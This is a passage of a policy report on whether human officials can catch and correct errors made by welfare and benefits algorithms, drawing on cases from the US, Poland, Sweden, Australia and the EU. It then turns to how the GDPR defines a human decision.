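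On 6 December 2026, the leaders of the agriculture committees in both houses of Congress unveiled a farm bill that would postpone the payments to fiscal 2030, which begins in October 2029 (Higham, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, 2026). The conservative House Freedom Caucus objected the next day (Times Republican, *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance*, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill by 8 December. The delay would give states more time to reduce their errors, but it would not by itself make wrongful denials count.

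States may already be responding to the incentive. *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) reports that the number of households on SNAP fell 9.9 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, while unemployment rose slightly. Bergh and Rosenbaum say some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get benefits. CBPP's *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) adds that the losses far exceed official forecasts and include many children, seniors and disabled people whom the new restrictions did not target.

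The same law extended work requirements and made some refugees and asylum seekers ineligible, so the fall can't be treated as a count of wrongful exclusions. The CAPER, which measures the share of denials and closures that were wrong, would be better evidence, but the latest one published as of June 2026 covered fiscal 2024, which ended nine months before the law passed.

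## Do officials notice when the algorithm is wrong?

An official can prevent a wrongful exclusion only if she notices that a flag is false. Agencies seldom know which flags were false, so much of the evidence on how often officials notice comes from invented cases or from accidents. Governments still rely on officials to catch these errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) calls human oversight a centrepiece of efforts around the world to regulate government algorithms, and criticises the policies that require it.

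Psychologists first documented automation bias in fields such as aviation and medicine, and they distinguish two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a false alarm, as when an official stops a pension because of a false flag, which leads to wrongful exclusion. An error of omission is failing to act because no alarm went off, as when an official misses an overpayment that the software did not flag, which leads to wrongful inclusion. People may be good at avoiding one kind and bad at avoiding the other.

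### Contrary evidence on the same page

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments run in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021. Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Some participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. All participants read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

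The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so anyone who dismissed her was following the score despite other evidence. If people defer to computers in particular, more of them should have dismissed her when the score came from the algorithm.

Participants in the three experiments were not clearly more likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants. In the first, with 605 citizens, 11.5 percent followed the algorithm and 11.9 percent followed the consultants. In the second, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, only 4.8 percent followed the algorithm, while 8.6 percent followed the consultants. The third experiment took place in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefit affair, and a third of the civil servants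 mentioned the affair when asked for an example of a public algorithm. The gap was smaller, and could have been chance, among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms. The civil servants' distrust may therefore have come from the news, and it may not last.

These results count against the idea that people obey a number simply because a computer produced it. They are much weaker evidence that officials catch errors, because the researchers put the contrary evidence in the same table as the score, while an official in a benefits office usually has to go and get it.

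The experiments also had no right answer, because nobody could know which of three imaginary teachers would do badly. A participant who ignored a score she had been told was 95 percent accurate may have been making a mistake rather than correcting one. The experiments can therefore measure how often people override advice, but not how often they catch wrong advice. Participants also made only one decision, with a tool they had never used before. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves warn that deference could grow as officials get used to a system that is usually right.

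### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study real decisions. Call screeners there take reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another call. The screener sees one score from 1 to 20, the highest across both predictions and all the children involved. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, a flag appears, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

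After the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model calculated some scores from false information. Most of the displayed scores were still close to the correct ones, but some were too low and others too high. The county disclosed the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw up to the end of 2017 with the scores they should have seen.

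Screeners did not rely only on the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the score was too low, and around 30 percent when it was not. The investigations suggest they were right to do so. More than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low later received county services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

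The screeners had information that the model lacked. They had the caller's account and could open the county's records on the family, which held hundreds of items on matters such as earlier welfare contacts and criminal history. Those records were correct even when the model had received a zero. Many screeners had done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. The tool did not explain its scores, which De-Arteaga and colleagues think could have helped or hurt. A list of the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records. The researchers studied the decisions afterwards, so they could not test which of these factors mattered.

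This is good evidence that officials can correct a machine, but most of it concerns scores that were too low, which are like frauds that the software missed. A family that the tool wrongly marked as high-risk is the equivalent of a false flag in a benefits office, and the screeners did less well with these cases. They sent 57 percent of the wrongly flagged calls for investigation, compared with 66 percent of all flagged calls, so they were only slightly more likely to reject a false flag than flags in general.

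Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova returned to the question with a different method in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022). They compared the wrongly flagged calls with similar calls that had no flag, and found that screeners were more likely to investigate the wrongly flagged ones. These families also seemed less likely to need services once someone had visited them. There were only 41 such calls, too few for a firm conclusion. The two papers are compatible. False flags influenced screeners less than true ones did, but probably still influenced them.

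Fogliato and colleagues also point out that the fault depended partly on the family's circumstances, so the families whose scores were too low may have been ones that would have worried any screener. The error was also unusually easy to notice, because a screener who opens the file and finds several earlier reports has reason to doubt a low score. If the model had received correct data and still misjudged the family, the file might have given her no reason to doubt the score.

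### Why Polish clerks rarely disagreed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile had no right to ordinary training and job programmes. About a third of the unemployed were placed there, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the German internet research institute HIIG. They could not appeal against the profile (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*), so the clerk was their main protection against a mistake.

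Formally, the program only advised the clerks, who made the decisions. But *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that clerks changed fewer than 4 percent of the profiles.

For 16 of the program's 24 questions, the clerks interviewed the people they were classifying and picked answers from a fixed list. The program then turned the answers into points using a formula that the ministry kept secret until a court made it public. One question was what the person would do to improve her chances of finding work, and the possible answers included working without a contract, although Polish labour law requires a written one. The ministry's handbook treated nearly every answer to this question as a sign of a good attitude, except for "I'm not prepared to do anything".

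Even a Polish clerk who knew the formula would have struggled to show that a profile was wrong. An official in Telangana can check whether a family owns a car, but the clerk had no comparable fact to look up. The law required help to be appropriate to the person's needs, but the ministry never tested whether the profiles matched anyone's needs. It tuned the formula to put about 60 percent of the unemployed in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the others. Later it changed the targets to 70 percent and 15 percent, and it estimated that this affected the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. A person could move to another profile even though nothing in her life had changed.

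The rules also made it easier to agree with the algorithm, because clerks had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same system, argues that researchers have paid too much attention to the limits of human thinking and too little to officials' circumstances. It identifies four kinds of influence on the clerks' oversight: policy, the organisation they worked for, their professionalism and the technology.

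According to HIIG, many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. Some clerks influenced the result through the answers they entered, so the computer produced the profile they had in mind and nobody recorded an override.

The 4 percent figure therefore understates how often clerks used their own judgement, which makes override rates a problematic test of human oversight. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which compares six American systems, including Allegheny's, judges whether oversight is nominal by how often reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendations. By that standard, the Polish clerks' review was probably nominal. That may be true for many of them, but the test misses cases where a clerk got the result she wanted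 by choosing a different answer from the list.

### Fraud findings with and without staff

Michigan's MiDAS system made most of its fraud findings alone, but staff took part in some of them, which seems to allow a direct comparison. In 2017 the state's unemployment agency reported the results of a review covering both groups. It found that 85 percent of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of about 22,600 findings with some human involvement. (The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of fewer cases.)

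The error rate was about half as high with human involvement, but staff may not account for all of the difference. If both groups had started with 85 false accusations in every 100, staff would have had to throw out about 73 of the 85 while keeping all 15 true ones to bring the error rate down to 44 percent. They would have caught 86 percent of the false accusations, a far higher share than the Allegheny screeners managed with false flags.

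The groups more likely differed from the start, since nobody assigned cases to them at random. The software may have decided alone mainly when claimants had not answered its questions, leaving staff with those who had explained themselves. Or staff may have received the cases with stronger evidence of fraud. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a proper interview to a few clicks. Staff may have caught many errors, but the comparison cannot show that they did.

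Still, the 44 percent means that nearly 10,000 wrong fraud findings got through even though a member of staff had been involved.

### Overriding a forecast

More recent research from Sweden suggests that officials can make things worse by overriding an algorithm. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish employment service. An algorithm predicted each jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months, then recommended either searching alone or joining a support programme, such as coaching or training. The caseworker saw the recommendation but not the prediction, met the jobseeker remotely, and decided whether to follow it.

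Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would get, so Rambjer could compare caseworkers almost as if in an experiment. Nobody can observe how a person who joined a programme would have done without it, so Rambjer used the fact that some caseworkers let many more people search alone than others did. If a caseworker let everyone search alone, the employment rate among her jobseekers would show how the whole group does without a programme. No caseworker did that, so Rambjer extended the trend across caseworkers to estimate what the rate would have been. Rambjer then repeated this for jobseekers above different score thresholds to see how the algorithm's choices would have turned out.

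The jobseekers whom caseworkers let search alone were 1.3 percentage points less likely to find work than those the algorithm would have chosen. Only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Caseworkers who overrode it more often also had lower employment among their jobseekers overall. Yet by the employment service's own count, the algorithm classified only 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random guessing.

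The Swedish caseworkers talked to the jobseekers, which gave them a source of information independent of the algorithm, but on average it did not help. This may be partly because they were not trying to do what the algorithm did. When caseworkers recorded that they had let someone search alone because she was likely to find a job, they did better than chance. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers' other aims were an important reason for their overrides. They may have wanted to give places to the people who would benefit most, who are not always the people most likely to stay unemployed. If so, most of them were not very good at that either, since overrides reduced employment overall.

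Judges show a similar spread in ability. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and other research in which some judges did better than the algorithm. Rambjer cites more encouraging work by Grimon and Mills, in which people and an algorithm working together improved outcomes in social services.

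A distinction from De-Arteaga and colleagues helps explain this. In some tasks, such as medical diagnosis, a person could in principle discover the truth now. In others she has to make a prediction, and even a very good judge will often be wrong. The Swedish caseworkers had to predict the future, but most questions about benefits concern the present or the past, such as whether a pensioner is alive or what someone earned last March. Even the Dutch risk score, which was a statistical estimate, led officials to look for an error that either was or was not in the claim. An official who investigates such a question has a much better chance of beating the software than one who has to predict who will have a job by summer.

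### Whose flags do officials believe?

Officials might also accept a machine's advice mainly when it fits their prejudices, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. In their second experiment, they gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Participants dismissed her 8.6 percent of the time when she had the Dutch name and 12.3 percent when she had the Moroccan one.

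This result is fragile. It was statistically significant only on a test that looked for a difference in one direction, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded people who had not read the task properly. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had written the scores. Among those who thought an algorithm had written them, the figures were 10.6 and 11.6 percent. The experiment was too small to establish that the two groups differed, but it offers little support for the theory that using an algorithm makes people feel permitted to discriminate.

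The civil servants in the third experiment did the opposite, dismissing the teacher less often when she had a Moroccan name (5.0 percent) than when she had a Dutch one (8.3 percent). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the childcare benefit affair had made them more alert to discrimination. They may also have given the answers they thought proper, since the invitation came from a panel linked to the government.

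In Allegheny County, screeners responded to the scores similarly regardless of the child's race. They investigated 62 percent of calls involving Black children and 53 percent of other calls, a gap of 9 percentage points. If the county had chosen which calls to investigate by score alone, the gap would have been 15 points. Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, increased racial disparities, according to research by Albright that Fogliato and colleagues describe. The judges were more likely to override a low or moderate risk score when the defendant was Black.

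The Swedish case is harder to judge. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers gave more places to people born in Sweden. This reduced a bias in the algorithm, but employment fell among Swedish-born jobseekers and did not change among immigrants. Officials' overrides can therefore reduce unfairness or add to it, and an agency has to check which groups gain and lose from them.

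### What makes an error visible

Above all, an official needs a source of information that would still be right if the system were wrong. The Allegheny screeners had the caller's account and the original records. An official in Haryana who looked up Dhuli Chand in the state's Family ID database would have found him listed as dead, because the mistake was in the database. Checking a flag against the data that produced it can reveal a software error, but an official needs outside evidence, such as a home visit, a payslip or a phone call, to discover that a record is false.

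The effort needed to get the information also matters. The participants in the Dutch experiments had it in front of them, and the Allegheny screeners got much of it as a routine part of taking a call. The Dutch tax officials had to request it from parents and wait, and the parents bore the consequences when it did not arrive. If an agency wants officials to use independent evidence, it can put that evidence in the file before they see the flag.

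The official must then be able to tell what the evidence proves. This is easy if the flag is based on a specific claim, such as that a family owns a particular car. It is harder if she sees only a score, and close to impossible if, as in Poland, the category does not correspond to any fact about the person. Experience probably helps too. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would do as well as those who had learned the job without it, which matters more as older staff retire.

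None of these researchers changed one condition at a time in a working benefits office, so nobody knows how much each condition contributes. Noticing an error is not always enough to get it corrected, as Dhuli Chand found at the district offices.

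## When can an official act on a doubt?

An official who suspects that the software is wrong may still let its result stand. She is more likely to act if she can see the data behind the result, has time to check it and has the authority to change it. It also helps if disagreeing takes no more work than agreeing, and if nobody will punish her for an honest mistake. In Australia, officials who assess older people's care needs speak to each person and often know a good deal about them, but since November 2025 most of these assessors have had to accept an algorithm's result.

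### A result that assessors must accept

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for services that help older people keep living at home. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which includes 11 clinical tests and questionnaires for use where relevant. An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level. According to internal papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), the level depends on what the applicant can do, how far her needs are already met, and "compounding factors" that make her case more complicated than similar ones.

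Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance promised assessors a way to override the result, but the department withdrew it before the system went live. In its talking points for the launch, the department told assessors that if they recommended ongoing home support, they must accept the level the algorithm assigned. They could override it only to recommend something else, such as end-of-life care or a place in a residential home. An official called an assessment delegate still formally makes the decision but can't approve a different level either.

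In *Senate Speech* (2026), delivered in March, the opposition senator Paul Scarr questioned whether the law required this. He pointed out that the ban was in a user guide, and that the rule the guide cited did not mention overriding. The department answers that the rule sets strict criteria for each funding level, so no other level would be lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also concluded in October 2026 that assessors had no authority to replace the result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). A rule can prevent overriding without mentioning it if it fixes exactly who gets what. Scarr still had reason to complain, because he sat on the committee that examined the rules, and nobody had told the committee that guidance would forbid overrides.

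The aged care minister, Sam Rae, says there has "always been human oversight" because a person carries out every assessment. Assessors use judgement when they decide which tests to give and how to record what they see. But if the formula produces a level that makes no sense for the person being assessed, they can only check their entries for mistakes. An assessor who is sure of her answers might be tempted to exaggerate them, much as some Polish job centre clerks chose answers to get the profile they wanted.

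An agency can find out whether officials have real authority by comparing its written guidance with a log of the changes they tried to make and what happened to each one. The Australian department already collects some of this information. When an assessor overrides the funding level, the system prompts her for a reason, and the department monitors the overrides. These records could show where trained assessors thought the algorithm was wrong. But the department planned to use the monitoring to make assessment organisations follow its guidance more closely, which would reduce the number of overrides without improving the algorithm.

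### What is known about the errors

By about June 2026, applicants had made 989 requests for review since the new system began, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024-25. The department had finalised 606 of them. It had confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59 percent of those 224 decisions. Another 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. These figures, from Liao, do not account for the other 65 finalised requests.

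People who think they got too little are the most likely to ask for a review, so the number of requests does not measure the error rate. The increase in requests does not prove that errors have increased either, because some disagreements that an assessor with an override could have settled on the spot now become formal requests.

Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Its members have a financial interest in higher funding levels, but some of the errors are hard to dispute. The tool repeatedly underestimated how urgently people needed help with motor neurone disease, which can disable someone within months. In June 2026 the government gave people with the disease a separate route to priority.

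The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, but did not test whether the system's results were clinically correct or count how many were wrong. The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 trial assessments from 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25, which it had used to refine the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

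Taylor Fry, the consultants who reviewed the trial data for the department, said it was outside their remit to examine whether the system was good enough to remove the human decision-maker. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it determine anyone's funding. They noted that assessors had rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial. Critics allege that the algorithm underestimates the needs of people with dementia. The shortage of test results could have caused this by leaving the algorithm with too little data on dementia, but nobody has shown that it did.

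According to an expert commentary in Aged Care Insite, each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate, and the errors compound when the tool combines them. The errors may not compound, because random errors can partly cancel out when a formula adds up several scores. The commentary's more convincing point is that no study has tested how well the results predict the care people go on to need. Without such a study, neither the minister nor his critics can say how often the tool is wrong.

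### What the Senate did

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill, jointly sponsored by the Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock, to restore the override, according to the Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill also had to pass the House of Representatives to become law. In August the Labor government moved to shut down debate on it, Aged Care Insite reports.

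On 18 August the Senate went further and agreed to a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, replace it with a tested system designed with clinical experts, and bring back human override. The Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026) prints the full text. The motion's claim that the tool was "systematically under-assessing" older people's needs is a political judgement rather than a measurement. The motion had no legal force, so assessors still had to accept the algorithm's results.

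In October the Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. Rae declined, although he conceded that the system "is not always getting it right", according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). He preferred a narrower procedure that Parliament had already approved, which starts on 11 January 2027. Under it, an assessor can advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone whose condition is too complex, and a departmental delegate can then agree to a different kind of assessment.

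This will help some people, but the assessor who has met the applicant cannot change the result, and the delegate who can authorise another approach has probably never met her. The procedure also won't help someone with an ordinary condition whom the formula assesses wrongly. A parliamentary committee recommended in November that clinicians be able to override the algorithm, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). An independent review of the algorithm is due in the first half of 2027.

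On the same day as its motion against the aged care tool, the Senate passed a law changing the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Weisenberger (2026), who campaigns against the law in *Robodebt encore?*, writes that it allows a computer program to make decisions and removes a right of appeal. The government emphasises the law's safeguards, above all for people who need continuous 24-hour care. Mark Butler, the minister responsible for the scheme, singles out this group in *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate*, as does the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing in *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*.

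An override can protect people whose difficulties nobody foresaw, as well as those covered by a safeguard for a named group, such as the current special route for motor neurone disease. If Weisenberger (2026) is right about appeals, some disabled people will have less protection than applicants for aged care, who have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider their funding level. According to Weisenberger's *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, the algorithm that the government plans to use for disability funding had not been validated by September. There is still time to test it before it affects anyone's support.

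### Seeing the data and having time to use it

Authority to act on a doubt is of little use to an official who cannot see how the software reached its result. The aged care rules set out the first two parts of the algorithm, but not the equations for the compounding factors. In October 2025 a departmental official wrote in an email that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Ombudsman called it a "technological black box". Both descriptions are fair, since the formula is simple enough for an expert to check, but only if the department discloses it. The department published more information on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

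An agency can test whether officials understand its software by giving them the inputs of a few real cases and asking them to explain how the software reached its answer. For flags based on other databases, it can also log which records an official opened before deciding. If most approvals come from officials who opened only the flag, the agency's review is nominal, whatever its procedures require. The log can't show whether officials understood the records they opened, and it omits phone calls unless they note them.

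Officials are usually short of time because of the queue. *Aged care single assessment system*, from Australia's national audit office (ANAO), reports that about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days. Rae says that half of applicants now wait less than a month, whereas some people used to wait up to ten months. He is comparing a median with a maximum, so the improvement is smaller than it sounds, but a shorter wait does benefit someone who can't wash without help. Speed is also easier to measure than accuracy, so managers may reward it even when assessors need another hour.

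Timestamps can reveal this problem. If an official approves a flag in two minutes when phoning the claimant takes ten, she did not phone. A quick approval alone proves little, since some cases are easy. The evidence is stronger if officials override less whenever the queue gets longer but the mix of cases stays the same. They are then probably approving doubtful results to keep up.

### Why reasons for overrides favour the machine

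Many agencies make officials justify disagreeing with the software but not agreeing with it, as Telangana did with Samagra Vedika. Under this rule, even a conscientious official who notices every error may be unable to correct them.

Suppose an official has seven hours to review 60 flags. Reading each file and deciding takes five minutes, or five hours in total. She correctly concludes that ten of the flags are false. Accepting a flag takes one click, but rejecting it takes another 30 minutes because she has to write a justification and attach evidence. She can reject only four in the two hours she has left, so the other six claimants lose their benefit although she knew the flags were wrong. Her catch rate is 40 percent, and her manager, who sees only four overrides in 60 cases, may conclude that the software is very good.

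Now suppose she has to write a two-minute note whichever way she decides. Each file then takes seven minutes, so the 60 files fill the seven hours exactly, and she can reject all ten false flags.

There is a reasonable case for requiring written reasons only when an official overrides the software. Written reasons discourage favouritism, and they make an official think before she overrides software that is usually right. Most of the Swedish caseworkers who overrode the employment algorithm would have done better to follow it. But an agency can get the same discipline by requiring reasons whenever an official stops a payment, whether or not the software recommended it. Officials may then copy the same sentence into every file, so someone has to read a sample of the notes.

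To find out whether rejecting a flag takes more work than accepting it, an agency can time both, starting when the official makes up her mind. It can also ask her to record how confident she is in the flag before she sees how much work each answer will involve. If she often records doubt about a flag and then accepts it, she noticed the problem but something else stopped her from acting on it.

### Who gets the blame

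An official may also expect more blame for rejecting a correct flag than for following a wrong one. If she rejects a correct flag, she is held responsible for the overpayment, and an auditor may find it. When she wrongly cuts off a claimant because of a flag, she can blame the software, and the mistake is less likely to be discovered because the claimant may never appeal.

In Australia, organisations face the pressure as well as individuals. The department awarded five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion to organisations that carry out aged care assessments and, according to its papers, will deal with improper overrides through contract management. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. Even so, a manager who wants the contract renewed has a reason to tell staff to accept the algorithm's results.

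An agency could use its personnel records to check whether it protects officials who override the software. It could sample officials who wrongly overrode the software and officials who wrongly followed it, then compare how many in each group received a warning, extra supervision or a poor appraisal. If only those who overrode it faced these consequences, staff will have noticed, and a memo encouraging them to use their judgement won't change much.

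### Losing the ability to disagree

Officials who stop investigating cases may lose the ability to investigate them. Before Robodebt, compliance officers learned from experience which employers reported wages for the wrong dates and what an honest mistake looked like. Officers who joined after the department stopped assigning them cases to investigate had little chance to learn this.

The effect can be slow enough to miss. If a fifth of an office's staff leave every year, only about a third of the original staff remain after five years, and their replacements will have learned the job with the software. The office may look well supervised in the first year because its reviewers still remember how to do the work themselves. By the sixth, an agency that gives its staff more time and authority may find that few of them know how to use either.

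This is a prediction, since studies of benefits offices have not followed officials for long enough to measure the loss. It also depends on what the software replaces. Australia's assessors still interview people, so they should keep that skill. But they no longer practise judging how much help a particular person needs, and they would need that ability if Parliament gave them back the override.

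An agency could check whether officials are losing their skills by giving old cases with known answers to staff who started before the software and staff who started after it, without showing either group the software's result. It should repeat the test every year, because the earlier group may do better simply from having more experience. It can also count how many cases each official investigates from scratch. An official who investigates none is probably losing her skills, even if her override rate has not changed.

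### Reviewing people the model chose

Even an official who meets all five conditions may get involved too late to prevent some of the harm. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has been testing a model on live claims for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. The model selects claims for review. An official then decides each selected case, but does not choose who is investigated.

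In an invented example, two groups each contain 10,000 claimants, and 5 percent of each group have been overpaid. A model selects 1,000 people from the first group for review and 200 from the second, and within each group it does no better than chance at finding overpayments. Officials judge the evidence perfectly and find 50 overpayments in the first group and ten in the second. But they also review 950 correctly paid people in the first group and 190 in the second. If one in ten of those people fails to send the documents in time and loses the benefit, 95 people in the first group and 19 in the second are wrongly excluded.

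An official wouldn't see this, because she reviews one file at a time and each decision looks sound. She can clear the claimant, but she can't undo the weeks of worry or the missed payment. The results would even seem to justify the model, since the first group produced five times as many overpayments.

To reveal the problem, the department would have to review a random sample of claims in the same way, ideally without telling officials which ones the model had picked. It would also have to publish how many people it reviewed in each group, how many were correctly paid and how many lost money because they did not reply. An override log would not reveal the problem, because the officials have nothing to override.

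### Officials also exclude people

Recent evidence supports the case against discretion. *The Effect of Means-Tested Transfers on Work* (Cook and East, 2023) studies first-time applicants for food assistance (SNAP) in one American state between 2013 and 2017. Applicants had to complete an interview, usually by phoning a state-wide line, and they got whichever caseworker picked up. Among people who applied at a similar time and needed the same kind of caseworker, the assignment was therefore close to random, as in the Swedish study of jobseekers.

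On average, 51 percent of applications succeeded. The chance of success was 1.4 percentage points higher for applicants whose caseworker was one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between caseworkers) more likely to approve than average. That is 14 more households per 1,000 applicants getting food assistance because of who answered the phone. The difference was still visible after two years, so many of those who missed out did not get assistance later either.

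The caseworkers followed the rules. They entered the applicant's information in a computer system, which determined eligibility. But about 40 percent of first-time applicants never completed the process, and the caseworkers with higher approval rates were more likely to help people finish it. Cook and East watched a caseworker at work and saw that if she did not follow up, an applicant could miss the deadline for documents and be denied automatically.

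An effect of 1.4 points is small compared with the 40 percent who dropped out, so the outcome depended little on which caseworker a household got. The effect may be small partly because the computer limited what caseworkers could decide. Some households that missed out may not have been entitled, although those whose approval depended on the caseworker resembled other applicants. The finding is evidence against giving officials free discretion, but also against the belief that a binding rule removes discretion. Everyone faced the same rule, and people still got different results because some officials helped more than others.

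New Zealand's wrongful benefit suspensions in 2026 are a warning against blaming software for every such error. According to the Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), Parliament rushed through a law change in 2025 that swamped the Ministry of Social Development with paperwork after it had lost hundreds of staff, and some people then had their payments wrongly suspended. The association, which is the union for ministry staff, says the law change was "processed by real people". Its statement names automation in the title but discusses it as something that could make future mistakes worse.

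The union has an interest in blaming job cuts, and it doesn't say how many people were suspended, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed. It also mentions thousands of pensioners who missed a winter energy payment, without explaining how that happened. On this evidence, the suspensions came from a badly prepared law and overworked officials. More discretion would not have helped, because staff had no time to use it. A program that blocked every suspension until an official had read the file might have helped.

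### When a binding rule protects people better

A binding rule protects claimants best when the law depends on a few facts that are easy to establish, such as age or the number of children in a household. In such cases, an official with discretion can only add delay or prejudice. Dutch officials who gave girls smaller student grants because girls could sew their own clothes would have done less harm under a binding rule. If a rule misstates the law, one court ruling can also correct it for everyone, whereas a claimant who meets a biased official may never find out that others were treated better.

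Rae's department makes a stronger version of this argument. Money for aged care is limited, and the algorithm is meant to give the same funding to people with similar needs. Experts can disagree about the same patient even when they use good tests, so two assessors with full discretion might give that patient different amounts. Deciding priority is even harder, because there are fewer places than people who want them. If an assessor moves one woman up the queue, others wait longer, and the families who argue best may gain most.

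The department's critics can reply that people who give similar answers on a form don't always have similar needs. Two people may both have trouble walking, but one is recovering from an operation and the other has a disease that will soon leave her unable to stand. Unless the form covers that difference and the formula gives it enough weight, the department will treat them alike, which is consistent but wrong.

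Rules can also let assessors override an algorithm in only one direction. Suppose the algorithm gives 50 people in 1,000 too little. Assessors with full discretion raise 30 of them to the right level but wrongly lower 40 people whose level was correct. That leaves 60 people with too little, more than under the algorithm alone. If assessors can only raise levels, 20 people get too little. The Senate's bill took roughly this approach, since it would let assessors step in when they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. Wrongly raising someone's level or priority would cost the government money or push other people down the queue, so somebody would still have to check the overrides.

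## What does the law count as a human decision?

In the European Union, a benefits agency needs special legal permission to let software decide a claim alone, but not if an official makes the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Stopping someone's pension plainly has such an effect. An agency therefore has a reason to put an official between the software and the pensioner, and courts have to settle how much that official must do.

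### More than a token gesture

Article 22's prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation can fully automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and safeguards her rights. Benefits agencies mostly need the third exception. Dutch law, for example, lets public bodies automate decisions that their duties require, unless the software uses profiling, which means evaluating or predicting something about a person from data about her. Under this law a program may calculate a student grant from coded rules but may not stop one because of a high risk score.

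Privacy regulators expected some organisations to add a person just for show, and addressed this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). A summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, explains that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having staff rubber-stamp the software's output, according to *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

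### When a score is already a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, focused on a credit score. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and demanded that it erase the mistakes. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

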